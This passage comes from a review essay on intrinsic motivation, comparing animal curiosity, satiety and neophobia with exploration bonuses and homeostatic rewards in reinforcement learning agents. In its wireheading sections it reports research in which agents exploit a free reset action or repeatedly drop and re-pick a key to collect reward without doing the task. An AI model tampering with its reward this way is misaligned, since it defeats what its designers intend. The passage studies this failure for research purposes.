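where $h_0$ is what the agent knew at the start. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten a nearby bush is better. The caterpillar can eat where it is or spend energy to inspect the bush. If later meals count for nearly as much as the next one, it should go and look, because it could stay at a better bush for good and would otherwise lose only the cost of the trip. If it discounts later meals heavily, it should eat. Watching a noisy television has no value on this definition, however surprising the pictures, because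 nothing on the screen helps the planner earn more.

Engineers have copied both the idea of intrinsic drives and the search that produces them. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) studies rewards, found by search, that agents receive for relieving simulated needs. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) compares how the intrinsic reward and the task reward would each change the policy, and adjusts the intrinsic reward to align the two changes.

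### Why the young might explore more

The right strength also depends on how much time is left. In the two-lever example, the new lever has a 40% chance of always giving a reward. Trying it first gains $0.2N - 0.3$ rewards on average over staying with the old one, where $N$ is the number of pulls left. That is a gain of 19.7 with 100 pulls left but a loss of 0.1 with one. A drive that weakened with age would follow the same pattern.

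People do seem to explore less as they grow up. In a 2019 review cited by *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley discuss reinforcement learning models fitted to the choices of people of different ages. Children's choices fit best with a higher temperature, the number $T$ in

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/T}},$$

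where $Q(a)$ is the learned value of option $a$. If one option is worth 1 and another 0, a person with a temperature of 0.5 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a person with a temperature of 2 picks it 62% of the time.

But a high temperature is weak evidence of curiosity. It measures how often someone departs from the option they value most, and a child might do that to learn something, because they are distracted, or because they have forgotten which option was better. Evidence from older animals is also ambiguous. Old mice seek novelty less than young ones, but young mice also sought it less when researchers suppressed their midbrain dopamine neurons, so the decline in old age could come from a failing dopamine signal rather than a schedule that evolution favoured.

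### One weight for the whole of training

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, show how much work it can take to choose a fixed bonus weight by hand. They trained agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent gets a reward only when it completes the task, using a count bonus, a curiosity bonus based on prediction error, and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. For each map and bonus, they tried weights from 1 down to 0.000001. The curiosity bonus worked best at 0.1 on a map where the agent must find a key and unlock a door. On another map of the same size, where it must open a red door and then a blue one, they settled on 0.000001, which is 100,000 times smaller.

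Tuning a bonus did not always make it helpful. On a map of four connected rooms, agents trained without a bonus could already find the goal, and all three ordinary bonuses lowered the average score. The agents with entropy and curiosity bonuses spent too long searching inside rooms.

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) reports a related pattern in chains of rooms. In the smallest map, an agent with a standard curiosity bonus finished slightly below one trained on task reward alone. The bonus helped with three or four rooms, but its advantage had almost disappeared by six. Turning on the spot changes what the agent sees, and the standard bonus rewarded turning more than the paper's own version did. The agent turned more and moved forward less. A larger weight would also have increased the reward for turning, so part of the problem was what the drive rewarded.

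### Bonuses that cancel out

Choosing a weight would matter less if the bonus could not change which policy is best. The shaping signal described earlier, $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, has this property, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. The designer picks $\phi$, called the potential, to be high in states that look promising. Over three steps, with each step's signal discounted back to the start, the agent receives

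$$\left[\gamma\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\phi(s_2) - \phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\phi(s_3) - \phi(s_2)\right].$$

The terms in between cancel, so the sum collapses like a telescope, and after $T$ steps only its ends remain:

$$\gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0).$$

If $\phi$ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows, and what remains is the same for every policy. Doubling the potential doubles this remainder but doesn't change which policy is best.

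If the run ends after a fixed number of steps, $\gamma^T\phi(s_T)$ does not vanish, and an agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends potential-based shaping to bonuses that depend on more than the current state, as most curiosity bonuses do. At the last step of each episode, the method cancels all the bonuses the agent has received. Lidayan and colleagues object that this makes little sense for information, because what the agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next.

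Their alternative is a potential $\phi(h)$ that depends on the whole history of training, never falls and has an upper limit. The number of different levers the agent has tried is an example. With 100 levers, a discount of 0.9 and $n$ levers already tried, the shaping signal is

$$\begin{aligned} \text{new lever:} \quad & 0.9(n+1) - n = 0.9 - 0.1n, \\ \text{old lever:} \quad & 0.9n - n = -0.1n. \end{aligned}$$

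Until the agent has tried every lever, the signal for a new lever is always 0.9 higher than for one it has already tried. After that, every lever carries the same signal, −10, and only the real rewards distinguish them. In Lidayan and colleagues' experiment, one lever gave a reward of 10 and the rest gave nothing. Agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without a bonus and then settled on the right one. Agents with an entropy bonus kept switching between the right lever and others because the bonus continued to reward variety.

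If a potential never falls and has an upper limit, the most that any policy can still gain from it shrinks towards zero during training. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shaped reward then eventually comes as close as desired to the best policy for the task. The limit is essential, and a count of all the screens an agent has seen would have none if a television could keep producing new ones. They suggest using the best accuracy the agent's predictive model has so far reached on a fixed set of examples, which watching television could not raise indefinitely.

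They also tested three versions of one bonus on a simulated car in a valley. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches a flag, and it has to climb the opposite slope first to build up speed. When they rewarded the car directly for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the flag, because reaching the flag ended the rewards. When they used that distance as a potential, the car no longer avoided the flag but learned no faster than without shaping, possibly because it lost the bonus whenever it rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, was equally safe in theory but took nothing away for rolling back, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner.

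### Reward matching in practice

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) turns the same principle into a method that works with almost any existing bonus. In reward matching, the agent receives each bonus, but the method later subtracts an amount that cancels it. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the method must subtract about 1.11 to cancel a bonus of 1 given ten steps earlier, because $0.99^{10} \times 1.11$ is about 1.

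Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained agents with and without matching, ten runs for each combination of map and bonus.

| Map | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Matched bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, small | Learned in 8 of 10 runs | Count and curiosity learned sooner; entropy learned in 8 of 10 | Reached the top score later than ordinary bonuses |
| Red and blue doors | Learned in 8 of 10 | Count and curiosity learned in all 10; entropy settled on a poor policy | Curiosity learned in all 10; count and entropy in 7 |
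| Four rooms | Learned, with unstable scores | All three scored lower than no bonus | Only entropy avoided a lower score |
| Key and door, large | Never learned | Count learned in 4 of 10; others never | Count learned in 6 of 10; others never |

Matching helped the count bonus on the hardest map and hurt it on the map with coloured doors, but with ten runs each, neither difference is large enough to rely on. There is clearer evidence that a matched bonus still changed what agents did. On an empty map, where the agent only has to walk to the far corner, the researchers compared where agents trained with and without a bonus spent their time, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2. The difference from the agent without a bonus was 0.42 for the ordinary count bonus and 0.79 for the matched one.

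This is consistent with the proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, because these agents stopped training before they had found that policy. Differing from the agent without a bonus is also not always bad, since that agent often took a poor route. The bonus's effects should cancel out in a long enough run, but a designer with a limited budget has no guarantee about the policy the agent has when the budget runs out.

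### Lowering the bonus when it costs reward

Another approach lets the bonus change behaviour but limits how much it may reduce task reward. Chen, Hong, Pajarinen and Agrawal proposed doing this through constrained optimisation in 2022. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe the method as raising the bonus weight when the agent needs to explore and lowering it otherwise.

A constraint of this sort can be written as follows. The agent maximises task reward plus bonus, on condition that its task reward $J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$ is no lower than that of a comparison policy $\pi_0$ trained on the task alone. The usual technique multiplies any shortfall by a number $\alpha$, which grows for as long as the agent breaks the condition. The policy then maximises

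$$J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + J_{\text{bonus}}(\pi) + \alpha\left[J_{\text{task}}(\pi) - J_{\text{task}}(\pi_0)\right].$$

Collecting the terms shows that the task reward now counts $1 + \alpha$ times, which is equivalent to a bonus weight of

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha}.$$

The weight falls from 1 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.1 at $\alpha = 9$. If task rewards are so rare that neither policy has found any, the condition holds and the agent explores at full strength. If the comparison policy starts to earn more, the weight falls.

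A weak comparison policy makes the condition too easy to meet. On the large map with a key and a door, agents without a bonus never learned the task. With such an agent as the comparison, the standard would be zero, and a curious agent could waste almost all its time and still meet the condition. The comparison policy would have to learn from what the curious agent had found.

Neither the constraint nor the constant weight uses the agent's age. Behboudian and colleagues (2022), whose method Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also describe, reduce a shaping bonus over training so that it has no influence by the end. This guarantees that the agent is eventually trained on the task objective alone, but it leaves open how fast the bonus should fall and whether different drives should peak at different times.

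### Evolving a schedule

*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts those choices to an evolutionary search. Its agents receive the full task reward throughout, plus three signals with weights that vary over training:

$$r(t) = r_{\text{task}} + 0.003\left[w_1(t)\, r_{\text{agency}} + w_2(t)\, r_{\text{novelty}} + w_3(t)\, r_{\text{reactivity}}\right].$$

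The agency signal is 1 whenever an action changes the agent's position, its direction or what it is carrying. Novelty is the usual count bonus. Reactivity is higher when the agent is closer to the goal. The three are loosely modelled on human development, in which newborns discover that their actions have effects, infants look for new things, and adolescents respond strongly to rewards.

Each of the three weights has five adjustable values spread over training, so a schedule consists of 15 numbers. The search starts with 12 schedules, trains a new agent on each, and scores the agents on task reward alone. It then uses the results to generate new schedules, continuing for 15 generations. This applies the optimal-reward idea on a small scale. Four evolutionary algorithms each ran the search on two MiniGrid tasks, and the best schedule from each was then used to train agents from ten random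 starting points. The table gives their average scores.

| Schedule | Key and door | Three rooms, key and ball |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| The same in reverse | 0 | 0.628 |
| All three equal throughout | 0 | 0 |

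On the first task, all four evolved schedules beat training without a bonus, but the gains were modest. Individual agents' scores typically differed from the average by about 0.1, and the study included no significance test. On the second task, three of the four schedules did worse than training without a bonus. Two of the algorithms arrived at equivalent schedules, under which seven of ten agents scored zero and the other three averaged about 0.89.

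The search scored each schedule on a single training run, so a schedule could score well by luck. On the second task, one of the first 12 schedules got the best score, and later generations did not improve on it. In animals, evolution tests a drive across many individuals and environments, as the formula for $r^*$ also requires, but a search with one run per candidate covers little of that variation.

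All the evolved schedules started with novelty as the strongest of the three signals, and none matched the order of human development. The study concludes that the developmental order is not enough and that the schedule has to suit the task. But the hand-made schedules may also have failed because their intrinsic rewards were too large. A signal of 1 with a weight of 1 adds $0.003 \times 300 = 0.9$ over 300 steps, nearly as much as the reward for solving the task, and solving the task ends these additions. An agent could therefore do well by staying near the goal without reaching it. Testing the same orders with intrinsic rewards a tenth as large would separate the two explanations.

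The evolved schedules don't show that curiosity should fade, either. On the first task, three of the four ended with novelty still the strongest of the added signals, while the best one switched to reactivity in the final third. But the novelty bonus shrinks with repeated visits, so a high weight late in training may have little effect in a small world the agent has already explored.

### What counts as new in a text

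Designers of language models face the same choice of weight, but first they have to decide what novelty means. In the usual training method, the model writes an answer to, say, a mathematics problem, and a program checks whether it is correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the terms used for other agents. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The chosen token fully determines the next state, so the only randomness comes from the model's choices.

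Counting states is useless here because almost every text is new. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token sequences. A model with a plain count bonus could collect the full bonus by rewording the same solution.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, measure similarity of meaning instead. A small separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, $z$, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The bonus compares a new answer with those in a memory $\Phi$:

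$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi} \cos(z, z') & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way. An answer whose closest match has a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one whose closest match has a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.6. A wrong answer earns nothing, however original it is. The memory keeps only the six most recent correct answers to each problem, along with the others from the current batch, so a method the model has not used for a while can count as new again, much as a rat regains interest in a chamber after time away.

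The point in training at which the bonus enters also affects its strength. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and its training depends on how each answer compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose all six answers in a group are correct, three with a novelty bonus of 0.01 and three with 0.02. If the bonus is part of $r_i$, the mean is 1.015 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the scores become −1 and +1. A trivial difference in wording then has as much influence as the difference between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. Hu and colleagues therefore add the bonus after this calculation, which leaves the six scores at 0.01 and 0.02. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025), whose method was called i-MENTOR in an early version and is now IMAGINE, also adds its exploration bonus after the calculation,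 to avoid distorting the comparison between correct and incorrect answers.

Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, and tested it on six sets of math problems. They varied the bonus weight while always using a second technique, restarting from promising partial answers.

| Bonus weight | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
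| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

Standard training, without either technique, reached 47.1% and 66.4%. A weight of 5 was therefore worse than no bonus, so restricting the bonus to correct answers is not enough to make a strong drive safe. At that weight, in a group split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, an ordinary correct answer scores 1 and a highly original one up to 6. The model may therefore learn mostly from unusual solutions, including those that reached the right answer by luck. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

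Rewarding different wording had less effect on the range of problems the model could solve than rewarding different meaning did. At a weight of 1, a bonus for short word sequences that had not appeared before gave nearly the same result on single attempts, 51.0%, but only 68.2% over 16 attempts.

There is still no principled way to choose the weight. Hu and colleagues tested four values on the same problems they used to judge the method and found that a weight of 1 worked best. The cap in CDE, the curiosity method for language models, limits the damage from a poor choice but adds another number to choose.

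### How these methods compare with the price animals pay

The usual sum of task reward and a weighted bonus resembles the way monkeys weighed early news against juice. But the monkeys gave up more juice for early news when more was at stake, whereas an agent with a fixed weight on information gain will give up the same amount of task reward for each bit, regardless of the stakes.

The value of information, as Lidayan and colleagues define it, grows with the stakes but is zero for news that cannot improve any later choice. People, monkeys and birds all gave up rewards to get such news. Animals seem to value news more when the stakes are higher, whether or not it is useful. None of the artificial methods above both scales with the stakes and assigns value to useless news.

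Shaping and reward matching fit the animal results less well. Both subtract the bonus later, and an agent that has learned to expect this has no reason to keep giving up reward. The starlings kept giving up food to learn the outcome early, as if their bonus was never subtracted.

A constraint on lost reward would also have stopped them. Rats come closer to following such a constraint, since they abandon the option with early news when it loses them too much food. But rats that always valued early news at the same amount of food would also abandon it once the loss exceeded that amount. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the amount of food rats will give up for early news falls after days of losses. A brain applying the constraint would also need a running estimate of what it could earn without its curiosity, and none of the recordings described so far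 has revealed one.

Age-dependent schedules have a plausible animal counterpart in the decline of exploration after childhood, although it is not known whether the drive itself weakens. Hu and colleagues reward novelty only when an act succeeds, which has no known counterpart in animals. The monkeys looked at new patterns even though the patterns had no effect on their juice.

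## Drives that fill up, and agents that fill them directly

An exploration bonus needs a weight, a schedule or a constraint to limit it, whereas hunger and thirst have a built-in limit called satiety. The need grows while the animal goes without food or water, and relieving it is rewarding. Once the animal has had enough, more food or water stops being rewarding.

### Reward as the relief of a need

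Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put satiety into the language of reward. Each need $i$ has a current level $h_i$ and a set point $h_i^*$, the level at which the body works best. The drive is the distance from the set points, and the reward is the fall in the drive:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}).$$

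The numbers $m$ and $n$ set how steeply the drive rises with distance. With $m = 2$, $n = 4$ and a single need, the drive is the distance squared. Suppose an animal's set point is 10 units of water and each drink supplies 2.

| Water before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same drink is worth less each time, and past the set point it is a punishment. It is also worth less when another need is strong. If the animal with 8 units of water is also 6 units short of food, the drink is worth only $\sqrt{2^4 + 6^4} - 6^2 \approx 0.2$ instead of 4. This fits evidence that strong needs suppress unrelated ones, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

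The formula works as a regulator only if the animal discounts later rewards. Keramati and Gutkin compare the drive to height on a hill walk. Without discounting, every metre counts equally, so climbs and descents cancel and the total depends only on where the walk starts and ends. An animal could become dangerously dehydrated and lose no total reward, as long as it drank later. With discounting, earlier relief is worth more. They prove that maximising discounted reward then also minimises the discounted sum of the drive.

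Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much a meal has helped, because they can't wait for digestion to find out. In an experiment they model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. But water delivered either way was equally effective at making them stop. Reward therefore seems to depend on the estimate, while satiety depends on what the body receives. Saccharin makes the estimate too high because it tastes like food but contains no calories.

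Other evidence fits the model less well. The review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that dogs given their daily calories through a vein did not eat less, although in the model their need had already been met. It also reports that rats work weakly or not at all for food delivered straight to the stomach, as the taste account predicts.

### Does curiosity fill up?

Animals habituate to a particular chamber or picture, losing interest in it with exposure. If curiosity could also be sated, an animal that had seen enough new things in one place would temporarily care less about new things anywhere.

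The animal experiments give little sign that the drive for information fills up. The monkeys in the gaze task kept looking for new patterns although the supply never ran out, and the starlings kept choosing early information. Well-fed pigeons pecked less for information about food, but feeding had satisfied their hunger rather than a drive for information. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of rats an hour among new objects and another group an hour among familiar ones, then comparing the two groups' interest in an unfamiliar object in a different chamber.

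### Why a limited need looks safer

Designers can give an agent needs that fill up, whether or not curiosity does so in animals. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) argues that such objectives are safer than ones without a limit, and introduces small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle them. In one, the agent senses how much food is in its body and loses points for too much as well as too little, so an agent that eats all it can will fail. Another adds water, and extra food does not make up for thirst. A third adds gold coins, which the agent can collect without limit but should not put ahead of eating and drinking.

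Limiting how much reward a drive can provide should reduce what an agent can gain from extreme actions. It should also weaken the effect described by Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it hard.

Limiting the reward doesn't limit the effort an agent might put into securing it. An agent rewarded for keeping a tank full could keep strengthening the tank's defences to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Giving the agent several needs helps, because if it only guarded the tank it would neglect the others. But neither measure helps if the agent finds a way to fill its needs without doing what they were meant to encourage.

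### Rats that pressed a lever instead of eating

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of their own brains. James Olds had noticed that a rat kept returning to the corner of an enclosure where he had given it a brief current through an implanted electrode. Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the current by pressing a lever.

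Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that without current, rats pressed a lever about 25 times in the first hour and then about five times an hour or less. When pressing stimulated the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control hunger and thirst, one rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

When rats ran a maze for stimulation alone, the time they took on their first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. They had received no shock since the day before, so they weren't relieving something like an itch left by the previous shock, as sceptics had suggested they might be.

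Olds's later article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, describes rats that had 45 minutes a day to press a lever for food, just long enough for an adequate meal. When the box also offered brain stimulation, they gave up food almost entirely and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. To reach the stimulation lever, rats also endured four times as much electric shock to the feet as hungry rats would for food.

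The effect depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed about 1,000 times whether the session lasted one hour or 24. Olds took this as genuine satiation, and found no sign of it with electrodes in the hypothalamus. At certain sites, rats pressed faster when they were hungry, so real needs still had some influence.

Stimulating a brain area that makes rats eat voraciously was among the strongest rewards, while stimulating an area that makes them stop eating was unpleasant. If reward were only the relief of a need, the results should have been reversed. Olds saw this as evidence against the theory that all reward comes from reducing a drive. He thought the theory had never fit animals that seek novelty. In terms of the formula, the stimulation rewarded the rat without bringing it closer to any set point, so with some electrodes the rat was never sated.

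*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* disputes the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. Rats that received it continuously for up to six weeks lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. But these rats did not have to press for the current, so it took no time away from eating. The result suggests that Olds's rats were in danger because they chose to keep pressing, not because of the current itself.

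### An agent with a reset action

In wireheading, an artificial agent increases its reward by interfering with the reward signal, or with what the signal measures, instead of doing what the designer wanted. The name recalls the wires in the rats' heads. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether limiting the reward prevents this.

The agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up, and to open or close doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little at every step up to a maximum of 1, and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The set point was zero and the drive was the sum of the squared needs, so the drive started at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. The agent gained reward when the drive fell and lost reward when it rose. It also received a reward of almost 1 for solving the task quickly.

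In half of the runs, an action that normally does nothing reset all three needs to zero. Agents that could reset their needs this way learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents that could not. In a second task, which also involved a key and a locked door, the counts were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. Metoyer also trained agents on the first task with task reward alone, in one of the four settings.

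| Reward during training | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward and needs, no reset action | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, with reset action | 1 of 20 |

The needs were a great help until the agent could reset them, and then they were worse than nothing.

### Why giving up the task doesn't pay

This failure is surprising because the reset cannot keep paying. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards for relief add up to

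$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

The terms in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. Suppose the agent resets its needs on the first step and earns 0.75. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps. By then the agent has lost $3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$, and a second reset earns back only that 0.03.

Discounting does not create a loophole. With a discount of $\gamma$ per step, the total over three steps, for example, is

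$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)(D_1 + \gamma D_2) - \gamma^2 D_3.$$

Both subtracted terms are zero or positive, and the same holds for longer episodes, so the total still cannot exceed 0.75. The loss from a growing need comes before the gain from relieving it, so with discounting, repeated resets produce a small net loss.

An agent that never solves the task can therefore earn at most 0.75. One that resets its needs once and then reaches the goal in 17 steps, a typical length for the shortest route, earns about 1.7 before discounting. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. In every one, the best route that used the reset once or twice and then solved the task earned at least 1.462 after discounting, so an ideal agent would use the reset and still solve the task.

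### Why the agents failed to learn

The agents' choices stayed close to random, unlike the rats' compulsive pressing. At the slower of two growth rates, they used the reset on 6 to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing evenly among seven actions. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of them. Even so, they collected 93 to 96% of the maximum relief reward. These results are better evidence that the agents failed to learn the task than that they learned to wirehead.

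Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent choosing at random would reset its needs about 91 times in a full episode, so they would never grow much, and it would collect almost all the relief reward without any skill. The agent could still learn from that reward, but mostly about when to press. The learning algorithm also rescaled its signal within each batch of experience, so frequent small rewards for pressing may have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Almost all the agents reached the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task first.

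Another possible cause, based on the formula, is that the reset removes most of the reward that guides the agent towards the goal. Without the reset, opening the door for the first time relieves a need of at least 0.5 and gives a reward of about 0.25 or more. If the agent reset its needs seven steps earlier, the need is only 0.044 and the reward is about 0.002. Losing that guidance alone should leave the agent no worse off than with task reward only, which was enough in 11 of 20 runs, so the rewards for pressing probably interfered with learning as well.

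A cap limits what an agent can gain by abandoning its task, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns the task. An ideal agent would compare 0.75 with 1.462, but a learning agent that has rarely reached the goal has little evidence that the larger sum exists.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then charged the agent for each reset.

| Cost per reset | Runs that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent on resets |
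|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had expected the penalty of 0.1 per reset to fail, with only about three runs learning the task. It may have worked because the relief an agent can earn is capped, and the penalty for eight resets exceeds that cap. At 0.01 per reset, the agents typically made 27 resets per episode, for a total penalty of only 0.27. The rats endured foot shocks to get stimulation of the hypothalamus, which had no known cap for the shocks to outweigh. Even with the 0.1 penalty, the agents learned more slowly than those without a reset action.

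### Other problems with needs that grow back

Some agents without a reset action exploited the needs in another way, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. None did this in 20 runs when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At a still faster rate, agents with this habit received a negative relief reward overall, between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because they kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum. The habit looks like perseveration, although each pick-up brought a small immediate reward. Metoyer suspected that it formed before the agents had found the goal, but starting them in the goal room early in training made no difference, and 10 of 20 still developed it. In the second task, agents repeated the behavior only briefly and then stopped.

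A need for novelty that grew back also worked worse than an ordinary novelty bonus. Metoyer tested agents whose only need was to see new views against agents given a count bonus that restarted in every episode. Averaged over tests during training, the agents with the count bonus solved the task 70% of the time. The others solved it 39% of the time when their need grew slowly and 6% when it grew faster. The advantage of the three-need version came mainly from rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door.

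All these results come from two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random choices, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents acted almost at random.

### A reward found by search

Metoyer designed those needs by hand. In the other study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer asked whether a reward chosen by search, as in the optimal-reward framework, would be more robust.

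The search covered four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief and a rate of regrowth. Two search methods each tried 120 combinations of these values and scored them by agents' average success rate during training on two tasks. In the reward chosen for the main tests, only the need for new views grew back, and the other three gave a reward once per episode.

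This reward helped on a task that the search had never used.

| Reward during training | Average success rate | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.4% | 0 of 20 |
| With a novelty bonus | 6.4% | 0 of 20 |
| With the needs found by search | 45.7% | 4 of 20 |
| With needs designed by hand | 76.8% | 20 of 20 |

The hand-designed needs had an advantage because they rewarded only new views, picking up the key, and opening the locked door. On one of the tasks used in the search, where they were not tailored this way, they did much worse than the needs found by search.

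Metoyer then added a free reset action to the other search task, which had a key, door and goal. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of a separate group of agents trained on task reward alone. The search had never included a reset action, so it could not reject rewards that were vulnerable to one. Similarly, natural selection could not remove rats' vulnerability to a lever that stimulates the hypothalamus, because their ancestors never encountered one.

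Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search. The reward found by search had positive weights on all four needs and a starting drive of 0.64, so an early reset was bound to earn reward, and Metoyer predicted the collapse from that number before running the test. The search also allowed negative weights. With a reset action available, it might have selected rewards with a starting drive of zero or less, which would give agents nothing for resetting on the first step. Those rewards could make learning harder, though, because combinations with positive weights on picking things up and operating doors tended to help agents learn.

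## Curiosity held back by danger

Unlike satiety, which weakens a drive once an animal has had enough, fear can stop the animal before it has had anything. A new object may be food or a trap, and many animals respond with both curiosity and neophobia, a fear of new things. In 2001 the ornithologists Russell Greenberg and Claudia Mettke-Hofmann argued that the attraction and the fear are partly separate processes, which would mean a bird can be strongly drawn to an object and very afraid of it at the same time.

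If so, an animal that approaches too readily may have a strong drive to explore or weak caution. Suppose it approaches whenever its drive exceeds its caution, and its caution drops to zero in a place it knows to be safe.

| Animal | Interest | Caution | Interest minus caution in a risky place | The same in a safe place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Strong drive | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
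| Weak brake | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last two animals behave identically in the risky place. They differ only in the safe place, where the animal with the weak brake is no more curious than a typical one.

### How wary different birds are

In *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic*, Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues (2013) point out that neophobia keeps animals away from danger but can also stop them from learning about new resources. They altered the natural surroundings of six closely related blackbird species and found that the migratory species were warier than the resident ones. One possible reason is that residents have longer to profit from what they learn about a place.

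*A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 136 species. Migrants were again more neophobic, and so were birds with specialised diets, which presumably gain less from trying unfamiliar food. Among crows and their relatives, species that use towns are less afraid of new objects than species that don't, according to the review *Development of cognition in corvids*. Town life may reduce fear, or only the bolder species may have moved into towns.

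The review also reports that ravens and carrion crows become more neophobic, or wary of new things, between the juvenile and sub-adult stages, while juvenile ʻalalā, a Hawaiian crow, are more neophobic than adults. An animal that explores less as it grows up may therefore be just as curious but more cautious.

### Dopamine that teaches avoidance

A mouse investigates a new object in bouts, approaching and then retreating. In 2018 Menegas and colleagues linked the retreats to dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear end of a structure that helps select actions. Dopamine activity there rose with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but did not track reward. After the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the area, mice still retreated from a new object at first but did not keep avoiding it as normal mice did. Mice also avoided an option that led to artificial stimulation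 of this dopamine supply. The signal therefore seems to reinforce avoidance rather than trigger the first retreat.

In 2022 Akiti and colleagues found that differences in this dopamine response predicted which mice would end up engaging with an object and which would avoid it. They explained the behaviour with a model in which novelty itself sets an initial prediction of threat, which experience then corrects. A simple version of the correction is

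$$T \leftarrow T + \alpha (h - T),$$

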